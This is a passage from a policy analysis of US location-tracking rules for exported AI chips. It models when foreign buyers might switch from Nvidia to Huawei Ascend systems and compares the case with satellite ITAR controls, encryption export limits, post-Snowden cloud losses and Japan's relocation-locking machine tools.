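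The legal risk, L, varies widely between buyers. A government ministry with no American chips has little that BIS can easily take away, but a neocloud with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs could lose its supply of replacements. Buyers who hedge therefore run a larger legal risk than buyers who leave completely. Lenders may also be wary because the prohibition covers financing, so a company that needs an international bank loan could struggle to finance Ascend chips even if it accepted the risk itself.

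Huawei's hardware also raises security concerns much like those about American tracking. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a foreign ministry can't assume Huawei could refuse a request. In 2019, British officials reported serious engineering flaws in the company's telecoms equipment, though they did not attribute these to the Chinese state. Owners can reduce the risk by disconnecting the cluster from the internet and inspecting every update, but that is difficult if they need Huawei's engineers to keep the system running.

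Renting may be worse on this point. ServerNews describes a new 1 billion yuan ($150 million) Ascend 950DT cluster for foreign users in Shantou, in southern China. The cluster is next to a landing station for undersea cables. It receives customers' data, processes it in China and sends back the results. A software company might accept that for translating product descriptions, but a defence ministry probably would not.

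### A worked example

Suppose a data centre needs as much computing as 1,000 B300s would provide over four years. The prices are Epoch AI's, and the other assumptions are deliberately simple:

- Servers, networking and installation add 40 per cent to the price of the chips.
- Each B300 uses 2 kW, including its share of the rack, and each Ascend uses 1.5 kW. These are close to the figures for the NVL72 and the CloudMatrix. Electricity costs 10 cents per kWh.
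- On paper, one B300 matches two 950DTs for running models, because of memory bandwidth, and five for training, which is the low end of Feith's range.
- The Ascends achieve 80 per cent as much of their paper performance as the B300s do. This is slightly better than in DeepSeek's test, to allow for improved software. The buyer therefore needs 2,500 Ascends for running models or 6,250 for training.
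- S is $3 million for running models, which pays ten engineers for a year at $200,000 each and leaves $1 million for testing and staff training. For training models it is $10 million.
- L is $3 million. Legal advice and security checks cost $1 million, and a 2 per cent chance of losing $100 million through penalties or lost US supplies adds $2 million.

| $ million over four years | Nvidia | Ascend, running models | Ascend, training models |
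|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40 | 50 | 125 |
| Other equipment | 16 | 20 | 50 |
| Electricity | 7 | 13 | 33 |
| Lifetime cost (C) | 63 | 83 | 208 |
| Software and staff (S) | – | 3 | 10 |
| Legal and security risk (L) | – | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 63 | 89 | 221 |
| Break-even T | – | 26 | 158 |
| Break-even T as a share of the Nvidia budget | – | 41% | 250% |

To justify switching, a buyer who only runs models would have to value avoiding tracking at more than $26 million, or about $26,000 per B300. The routine cost of tracking is far lower. Even if sellers passed on the full high estimate of $125 per chip a year for electronic checks, this buyer would pay $500,000 over four years. Adding a compliance officer at $150,000 a year would bring the four-year total to $1.1 million, less than 2 per cent of the budget.

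Fear, principle or politics would have to account for the remaining $25 million. A defence ministry might well value secrecy that highly, but a company that rents out GPUs for profit almost certainly would not.

The example may overstate the cost of the 950DT, which has smaller dies than the 910C and may use less than 1.5 kW. But it also leaves out the cost of the building, which would be higher for the Ascends because 2,500 of them need 3.75 MW, compared with 2 MW for the B300s.

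### What moves the threshold

For a buyer who runs models, electricity prices matter less than the seller's terms or the quality of the software:

| Change to the example | Break-even T ($ million) | Share of the Nvidia budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 41% |
| Electricity at 5 cents per kWh | 23 | 39% |
| Electricity at 30 cents per kWh | 38 | 50% |
| Ascend software as efficient as Nvidia's | 10 | 15% |
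| 20 per cent off the Ascend system | 12 | 19% |
| Cheap loan for the Ascend system | 13 | 20% |
| Discount and cheap loan together | 1 | 2% |
| Nvidia delivers a year later than Huawei | 2 | 3% |

A sixfold rise in the price of electricity adds only 11 percentage points, because hardware makes up most of the cost. A limited grid connection is a bigger obstacle. A site with only 2 MW could power 1,333 Ascends, which would do the work of about 530 B300s, so the buyer would need a second site for the rest.

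The loan in the table covers the full $70 million price of the Ascend system, with the principal due after four years. The buyer pays 3 per cent interest instead of its usual 9, which saves $4.2 million a year and is worth about $13.6 million today. Together with a 20 per cent discount, the loan nearly eliminates the gap, so the $1.1 million in routine tracking costs would then be almost enough to make the buyer switch. Anyone who saw only the final order and heard the buyer complain about tracking could easily blame tracking for a switch due almost entirely to the loan and the discount.

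The US government's AI exports programme is also supposed to include loans. A loan for the $56 million Nvidia system at the same interest rate as the Chinese loan would be worth about $10.9 million to the buyer, offsetting most of the Chinese loan's advantage.

Without any tracking burden, Huawei would have to cut the price of its system by about 90 per cent to make switching from US chips worthwhile for a buyer who trains models, and by 37 per cent for a buyer who only runs them. Huawei has little commercial reason to offer either discount while Chinese customers are waiting for its chips, so deep discounts abroad would probably need support from Beijing.

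Hedging costs more per chip than a full switch, because the buyer pays for engineers and lawyers no matter how few Ascends it orders. Suppose the data centre keeps 900 B300s and replaces the other 100 with 250 Ascends. The extra computing cost falls to $2 million, but if S and L stay at $3 million each, the buyer pays $8 million extra to replace $6.3 million of Nvidia computing. A small trial on Huawei's cloud would cost much less, so some hedging may never appear in chip export figures.

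### Buyers near the threshold, and buyers in a queue

The buyers closest to the threshold run small or medium-sized models, have spare electricity, own few American chips and can get a Chinese state loan. They also have some reason to assign T a high value. Egypt's planned government clusters fit parts of this description, especially the two that would only run models, and Malaysia's national AI project may too. Developers of leading models and neoclouds whose customers rely on CUDA are much further from the threshold.

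Huawei may not deliver even to a buyer past the threshold. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put its foreign sales plans on hold. A buyer who gets a first batch can't be confident of getting a second, or spare parts in 2029. The Shantou cluster and the overseas cloud service suggest that Huawei may prefer to sell computing abroad from machines it can also use for Chinese customers.

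Waiting for Nvidia chips can push a buyer towards Huawei even if the buyer doesn't mind tracking. Suppose each month without the new servers costs the data centre $2 million in lost business or rented capacity. If Nvidia delivered 13 months later than Huawei, the delay would cost as much as the $26 million gap.

A quota can make T irrelevant. If the United States lets the buyer have only 500 of the 1,000 B300s it wants, the buyer has to replace the other 500 with Ascends or do less work, whatever it thinks of tracking. For a buyer refused all 1,000, Ascends make sense if the computing is worth more than the $89 million they would cost in total.

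BIS's November rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets no fixed quota, but a refused licence limits a buyer's access as a quota would, and a slow one makes the buyer wait. Brazil may be worth watching, since its companies now need a US licence for Nvidia's best chips and Huawei has been considering Latin America, as Patrick reports.

The rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. If an American cloud company and a local one built next to each other in Johor, with the same chips and the same location checks, only the local company would need a licence. If the local company gave up waiting for its licence and switched to Huawei while the American company stayed with Nvidia, tracking could not explain the difference.

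## Earlier cases in which US controls or surveillance fears met foreign buyers

Nobody can yet test whether tracking would help a rival overtake American chips over many years, but several older cases give some idea. After the United States put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1999, American makers lost about a third of their market share, then regained it under the same rules. The gloomiest forecasts of losses for American cloud companies after the 2013 Snowden disclosures proved far too high, although China's government did drop some American suppliers. The closest parallel to chip tracking comes from Japan, where manufacturers have long fitted machine tools with devices that lock them if moved. Foreign orders for Japanese machine tools still reached a record in 2025.

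### Satellites under arms-export rules

From 1976 the United States regulated exports of commercial satellites as weapons, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) describes how satellites moved to the Commerce Department's lighter export rules in 1996. Around the same time, two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-owned satellites, and two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find out why. Some members of Congress blamed the lighter rules for letting China learn things that could improve its missiles, and in 1998 Congress voted to put satellites back under ITAR.

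ITAR placed a heavy burden on buyers. Under Commerce's system, one export licence also covered later technical discussions between the manufacturer and the customer, but under ITAR those discussions could need further approval. A satellite classed as a weapon also fell under the US arms embargo on China, so its owner could not launch it on a Chinese rocket.

Buyers had a good alternative in Europe. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the American rules. The Indonesian operator Indosat ordered one so it could launch it on a Chinese rocket, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). In the same article, an executive at Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite equipment, said the company had cut its use of American suppliers because licensing delays were "unacceptable". Some governments reportedly kept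 American bidders out by setting deadlines that nobody who needed ITAR approval could meet.

Estimates of the damage vary a lot. Hoffner cites a 2007 government study in which the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) gives CSIS figures of 83 per cent before the change and 50 per cent afterwards, while Alcatel's share rose from about 10 per cent to over 20. Breaking Defense, also citing CSIS, reports that the American share of "space commerce", which may include more than satellites, fell from about 70 per cent to under 30 by 2008.

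Estimates of lost sales also vary widely. An industry association quoted by Breaking Defense put them at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. The Space Review estimated $2.5 billion to $6 billion after talking to satellite executives, who could identify only three to six lost contracts outside China.

American export rules were probably not the main cause of the fall. Hoffner notes that the industry's statistics count a satellite in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The first ITAR-free satellite was launched in April 2005, so such satellites can explain very little of the drop in 2002–05. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s is a better explanation, since it bankrupted American satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar. However, some customers may have chosen ordinary European satellites just to avoid American paperwork, and the launch dates don't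 rule that out. Via Satellite (2000) reported that buyers thought American satellites were harder to buy, but could not determine how much of the decline the controls had caused.

The recovery fits the industry's argument less well. By 2009 the American share was close to its old level, and in 2013 it reached 69 per cent, with ITAR still in force. A satellite launched in 2013 might have been ordered in 2007, so customers were returning to American manufacturers while Europeans were still advertising ITAR-free models. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had abandoned its ITAR-free range. The State Department also discovered that the best-selling model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some American suppliers had not obtained the necessary licences.

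Congress loosened the ITAR rules on communications satellites anyway, in a change that took effect in November 2014 but kept the ban on sales to China. Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) reports that State and Defense officials had concluded that these satellites could conditionally leave the weapons list without threatening national security. Some congressional staff called ITAR-free satellites the most persuasive argument for reform, even though hardly anyone was selling them by then. Hoffner thinks a more likely motive was shrinking military space budgets, which made commercial sales more important to the industry.

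ITI's prediction about "tracking-free" chips is more believable because Alcatel, a foreign company, advertised freedom from an American rule as a selling point. But ITAR delayed purchases and ruled out using a whole country's rockets, and a location check would do neither. The satellite case is therefore a better guide to the effects of slow BIS licensing than to the effects of tracking.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

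In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of encryption that American companies could export. A cipher's strength depends partly on the length of its key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. For much of the decade, companies could freely export little beyond 40-bit encryption, which has about 1.1 trillion possible keys, few enough for a determined attacker with enough computers to try them all. Some companies made one version of a product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else.

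The government also wanted to be able to read encrypted messages within the United States, and its first attempt was the Clipper chip. According to Skoob's description of the book *Privacy on the Line*, the public consultation on Clipper drew 300 letters against it and two in favour. The government adopted the standard anyway, and the FBI bought 9,000 Clipper telephone devices, but few others wanted them. In May 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the system, and New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes this discovery as the final blow. Officials then promoted "key escrow" in software, where users would leave a copy of their keys with a third party, from whom investigators could obtain it.

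Foreign buyers could easily get encryption outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* records American companies' complaint that the export limits helped foreign competitors who did not face them. A foreign programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics and copy it for almost nothing, whereas making a rival AI accelerator requires an advanced factory and scarce memory. The law article *It Came From Planet Clipper* argues that the Clipper chip would hurt American sales if comparable foreign products without a wiretap were available.

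The best-known forecast was that limits on encryption exports would cost American companies as much as $60 billion, a figure repeated in Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. The number came from a study sponsored by 13 large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, according to a newspaper item copied to a mailing list (DRG, 1996, *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*). The companies expected to lose up to 30 per cent of $200 billion in computer sales in 2000. Losses that large would have required a great many customers to reject entire computer systems because of weak encryption.

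The forecast of lost sales was never tested, because the government abandoned key escrow and, in January 2000, lifted most of the export limits, just as the year of the predicted losses began. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the industry's warnings about lost growth decided the matter, but accepts that the real reason is unknown. Privacy campaigners also opposed the policy, and Clipper had technical problems. The episode shows that a forecast of lost sales can help change a policy even if nobody ever learns whether it was right.

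Even an accurate forecast of lost sales would overstate the harm to the economy. If a company loses a $100 sale that would have cost $90 to fulfil, and its workers find something else to make, the country loses closer to $10 than $100. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* makes this point about US controls in general, and puts their direct cost at between $500 million and $14 billion in recent years. Lost sales can still help rivals, because a competitor gains experience from a sale even if losing it does little harm to the American economy.

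In the encryption debate, many companies agreed that storing a spare key was useful in case an employee lost the original, but they objected to the government deciding who could hold it. Flynn makes much the same distinction today between a seller that checks its own chips and a government that orders the seller to do so. But a location check neither makes the product worse, as weak encryption did, nor exposes private messages, as key escrow did.

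### After Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, gave journalists secret documents about American surveillance. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from American internet companies. A foreign company that rented computing from one of these firms could move its data to a local provider, build its own data centre, or stay and encrypt more of its files.

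Within weeks, analysts were forecasting how many customers would leave:

| Source | What the figure covers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, August 2013 | American cloud companies, to 2016 | $22–35 billion |
| Forrester, August 2013 | IT service providers as a whole, to 2016 | Up to $180 billion, or 25% of revenue |
| Forrester, later estimate | American cloud and outsourcing companies, over three years | $47 billion |

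The lowest figures are from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank separate from ITI. ITIF (2013) expected foreign cloud companies to "ruthlessly exploit" the perceived weakness of their American rivals. The research firm Forrester thought ITIF's figures too optimistic. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* gave a much higher figure, but only on the condition that customers cared more about spying than about the benefits of the cloud.

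Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* later reported that fewer than a third of non-American companies had moved data away from American partners, and it cut Forrester's estimate of losses to about a quarter of the original maximum. The new estimate was still higher than ITIF's, but it also covered outsourcing, so the two are hard to compare. AIwire (2015) describes a later update in which ITIF argued that the whole American technology industry had suffered and that losses would "far exceed" its first forecast. One example was a German insurer that pulled out of a deal with Salesforce, which contributed to an estimated $124 million shortfall in Salesforce's quarterly sales.

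Although $47 billion is a large sum and buyers who left in 2014 may never have returned, the non-US cloud companies expected to benefit did not replace the American ones. Flynn told the Senate that in 2026 the European Union was still discussing how to assess its reliance on foreign cloud services, so thirteen years after Snowden, Europeans still depended on those services enough to worry about it.

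Cisco, the American networking equipment maker, seemed to be affected faster. In the quarter to October 2013, its orders fell by 30 per cent in Russia, 25 per cent in Brazil and 18 per cent in China, India and Mexico (Fortune's *Cisco may now be better at seeing the future than thriving*, 2013). The next quarter, orders from Brazil, Russia, India and China together fell by 12 per cent (eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets*). In a later quarter, orders from China fell by 23 per cent (Business Insider's *Everything Cisco Is Saying About Emerging Markets Is Depressing*).

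Snowden's disclosures do not explain all of Cisco's slowdown. Its chief executive, John Chambers, said he did not think surveillance was the main factor across emerging markets, but added, "I do think it is a factor, however, in China" (TahawulTech). Goldman Sachs attributed about two-thirds of the slowdown to Cisco's own problems and the rest to the world economy. Surveillance is also unlikely to have been the main cause because orders fell exactly as much in Mexico and India as in China, and rose slightly in Europe, where the disclosures had caused an uproar.

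The evidence from Chinese government purchasing is clearer. Cisco had 60 products on a central government purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014, according to a Reuters analysis in Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015). Apple, the security firm McAfee and the software company Citrix also lost their places. The Register's *Intel, Apple and Cisco crossed off Chinese Gov's kit list* (2015) reports that the number of foreign suppliers on the list fell by a third, although Cisco denied the story.

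Even here, fear of spying was only one possible motive. The list grew by more than 2,000 products over the same two years, and almost all the additions came from Chinese makers, according to SHINE's *Government drops foreign brands*. A government that only wanted to avoid the NSA could have bought from Swedish or Finnish companies, yet foreign suppliers in general lost ground. The list also mattered less than the headlines suggested, because it covered smaller direct purchases and ministries could still buy unlisted products through a competitive tender, according to Republikein's *China drops leading tech brands for certain state purchases*. As with Nvidia's H20 a decade later, American behaviour gave Beijing a reason for a policy that also helped Chinese companies.

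### Machine tools that lock when moved

Japan restricts exports of the most precise machine tools, which cut and shape metal, because they can make parts for missiles and uranium-enrichment centrifuges as well as car engines. As with chips, the difficulty is preventing diversion after the sale.

Japanese machine tool makers responded with relocation detectors. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) shows the warning buyers see on such a machine, which is that moving it or shaking it too hard will stop it from working. Mazak is one of the largest makers, and the owner of a Mazak machine that has been moved must get a code from the company, different each time, to restart it, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*.

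DMG MORI, a Japanese-German company, goes further. Its employees record the GPS position of the planned site, then travel there and unlock the machine only if its position matches (DMG MORI's *Export Control*). A machine moved without permission stays off. A similar procedure for AI chips would require an Nvidia engineer to fly to Johor, for example, each time a neocloud there moved a server to another building.

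Fitting the detectors is partly voluntary and partly required. Mazak announced that it would fit them to every new machine it sold, and DMG MORI says it equips all of its machines. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs the country's export controls, at first used incentives. Buyers of controlled machines normally had to promise to get the exporter's consent before moving them. In November 2009, a METI notice waived this promise for certain machines with a detector if they were moved within the same country and kept the same owner and user. Buyers still had to ask the maker for a password, which the maker could give out only with the exporter's agreement. METI extended the arrangement to more types of machine in October 2010.

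In March 2014 METI made the detector compulsory for stock sales, which are exports in which a local dealer buys a machine before finding a final customer. CISTEC (2015), a Japanese export-control association, described the effects in a letter to the ministry. Dealers in China and India could stock controlled machines for the first time, provided the machines had detectors. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and several other places, METI had already allowed stock sales, so the change burdened dealers without benefiting them.

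CISTEC asked METI to exempt seven of these places. Companies surveyed by CISTEC said that a detector would make small lathes too expensive to compete, and that makers without a local service network had to send staff from Japan to enter passwords. In the letter, CISTEC complained that Japanese companies already had to supervise exported machines much more than their American and European competitors did. It is unclear whether METI agreed to the exemption.

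These complaints about cost and service are specific and believable. CISTEC did not report that customers feared the Japanese government would misuse the detectors. Cost is also a much smaller problem for accelerators, since electronic location checks would cost very little compared with the chips.

According to JMTBA (2024), buyers' assurances are also commitments to the government, through METI, and remain in force until the buyer sells or scraps the machine. A buyer who breaks one may also lose service on other machines, even those used properly. The Chip Security Act has no comparable provision for honest buyers.

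Mazak's American president accepted that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with detectors. But foreign orders for Japanese machine tools rose by 11.5 per cent in 2025 to 1,163 billion yen, nearly three-quarters of all orders (FreightWaves' *Japanese machine tool orders surge in December 2025, signaling robust industrial momentum*). If many customers had refused the machines, foreign orders should have fallen, because buyers could turn to European, Korean or Taiwanese makers. Foreign orders that year were a record, according to Seisanzai Japan, which also reports a 28.1 per cent rise in orders for machining centres with five or more axes, the sort of advanced machines that export controls tend to cover. It says much of the demand from Asia late that year came from China and India. Total orders in October 2026 were 42.5 per cent higher than a year earlier (dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine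 Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026)).

These totals can't prove that detectors had no effect on sales. They include many uncontrolled machines without detectors, and investment cycles and exchange rates affect them far more than a locking device could. Japan might have sold more without the detectors. The totals do rule out a broad move away from Japanese machine tools, and nobody has documented a smaller one.

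The Japanese case also shows how the bargain proposed by supporters of chip tracking can work. METI relaxed its paperwork in 2009 and opened stock sales to China and India in 2014. In May 2025 it made machines with detectors eligible for a bulk licence to some destinations, so exporters no longer need separate permission for each sale (METI's May 2025 summary of its rule changes). But the rewards came slowly. In October 2021, JMTBA and CISTEC (2021) were still asking METI for concrete incentives, noting that it had praised the first companies to adopt detectors back in 2007. They wanted METI to stop treating an unauthorised move as a violation if photographs showed that the machine had locked itself, since nobody could use a locked machine to make weapons. Foreign chip buyers might wait just as long for easier licensing.

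This comparison has a major limitation. Japan is not known for spying on its trading partners, and a machine tool holds much less sensitive information than a ministry's AI cluster. Some buyers who would accept a Japanese lock on a machine tool might therefore refuse a US location check on AI chips.

### Three conditions, then and now

Buyers should be most likely to leave when a rival offers something of similar quality, when their government is willing to direct purchases, and when they can see the burden for themselves. The cases compare as follows:

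| Case | Similar rival | Government directing purchases | Visible burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Yes, in Europe | Sometimes, through tender deadlines | Yes: delays and no Chinese launches | American share fell, then recovered under the same rules |
| Encryption | Yes | Not a major factor | Yes: weaker products or a government-accessible key | Clipper failed and the US changed its policy |
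| Cloud services after Snowden | Few as large | Rarely | Only through the news | Under a third of foreign companies moved data |
| Cisco in China | Yes, including Huawei | Yes | Only through the news | Removed from a government purchasing list |
| Machine tools | Yes | None known | Yes: the machine locks | Record foreign orders in 2025 |

The machine-tool case suggests that a good rival product and an obvious burden are not enough by themselves to make buyers switch. Satellites also had both, and American companies may have lost some business, perhaps because ITAR interfered with the purchase itself, whereas a detector in a machine tool does not affect an owner who leaves the machine where it is. Cisco's products in China had no new restriction that a customer would notice, yet the company lost its place on the government procurement list because the state controlled that list. Five cases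 are too few to establish a rule, especially when the causes of three are disputed, but they give some reason to watch governments more closely than individual buyers.

No rival is yet close to Nvidia in AI accelerators for training large models, though the gap is smaller for running them. This could change if the Ascend 960 performs well after its planned launch in 2027 and China learns to make enough fast memory for it. Even then, the satellite case offers American companies some reassurance, because Alcatel doubled its share but did not stop its American competitors from recovering.

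Only China is known to direct private companies' purchases of accelerators on a large scale. Egypt and Malaysia can choose the chips for their own national projects, but most of Malaysia's data centres are private. But a government could change its policy much faster than Huawei could build new production lines. A ministry could exclude tracked chips from public tenders with a single clause, perhaps copied from another country.

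How visible the burden becomes depends mainly on Washington. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes location verification as a way to improve oversight with minimal effort, and a neocloud's customers would probably never notice it. But an operator would notice an inspection, or a demand from BIS to explain a missed reply. If Congress adopted Representative Foster's idea of a licence to operate each chip, accelerators would become much more like Japanese machine tools, with the important difference that the US government would control the lock. A leak could also suddenly make the burden more visible. If documents showed that an American agency had used location data for something other than catching smugglers, buyers who had never thought about the signed replies leaving their data centres would start to think about them.

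Any effect on market share would also take time to appear. If Commerce imposes the first requirement in December 2027, buyers will have ordered most of the chips delivered in early 2028 before then. As with satellites, orders and tender wording will be useful evidence long before sales figures are.
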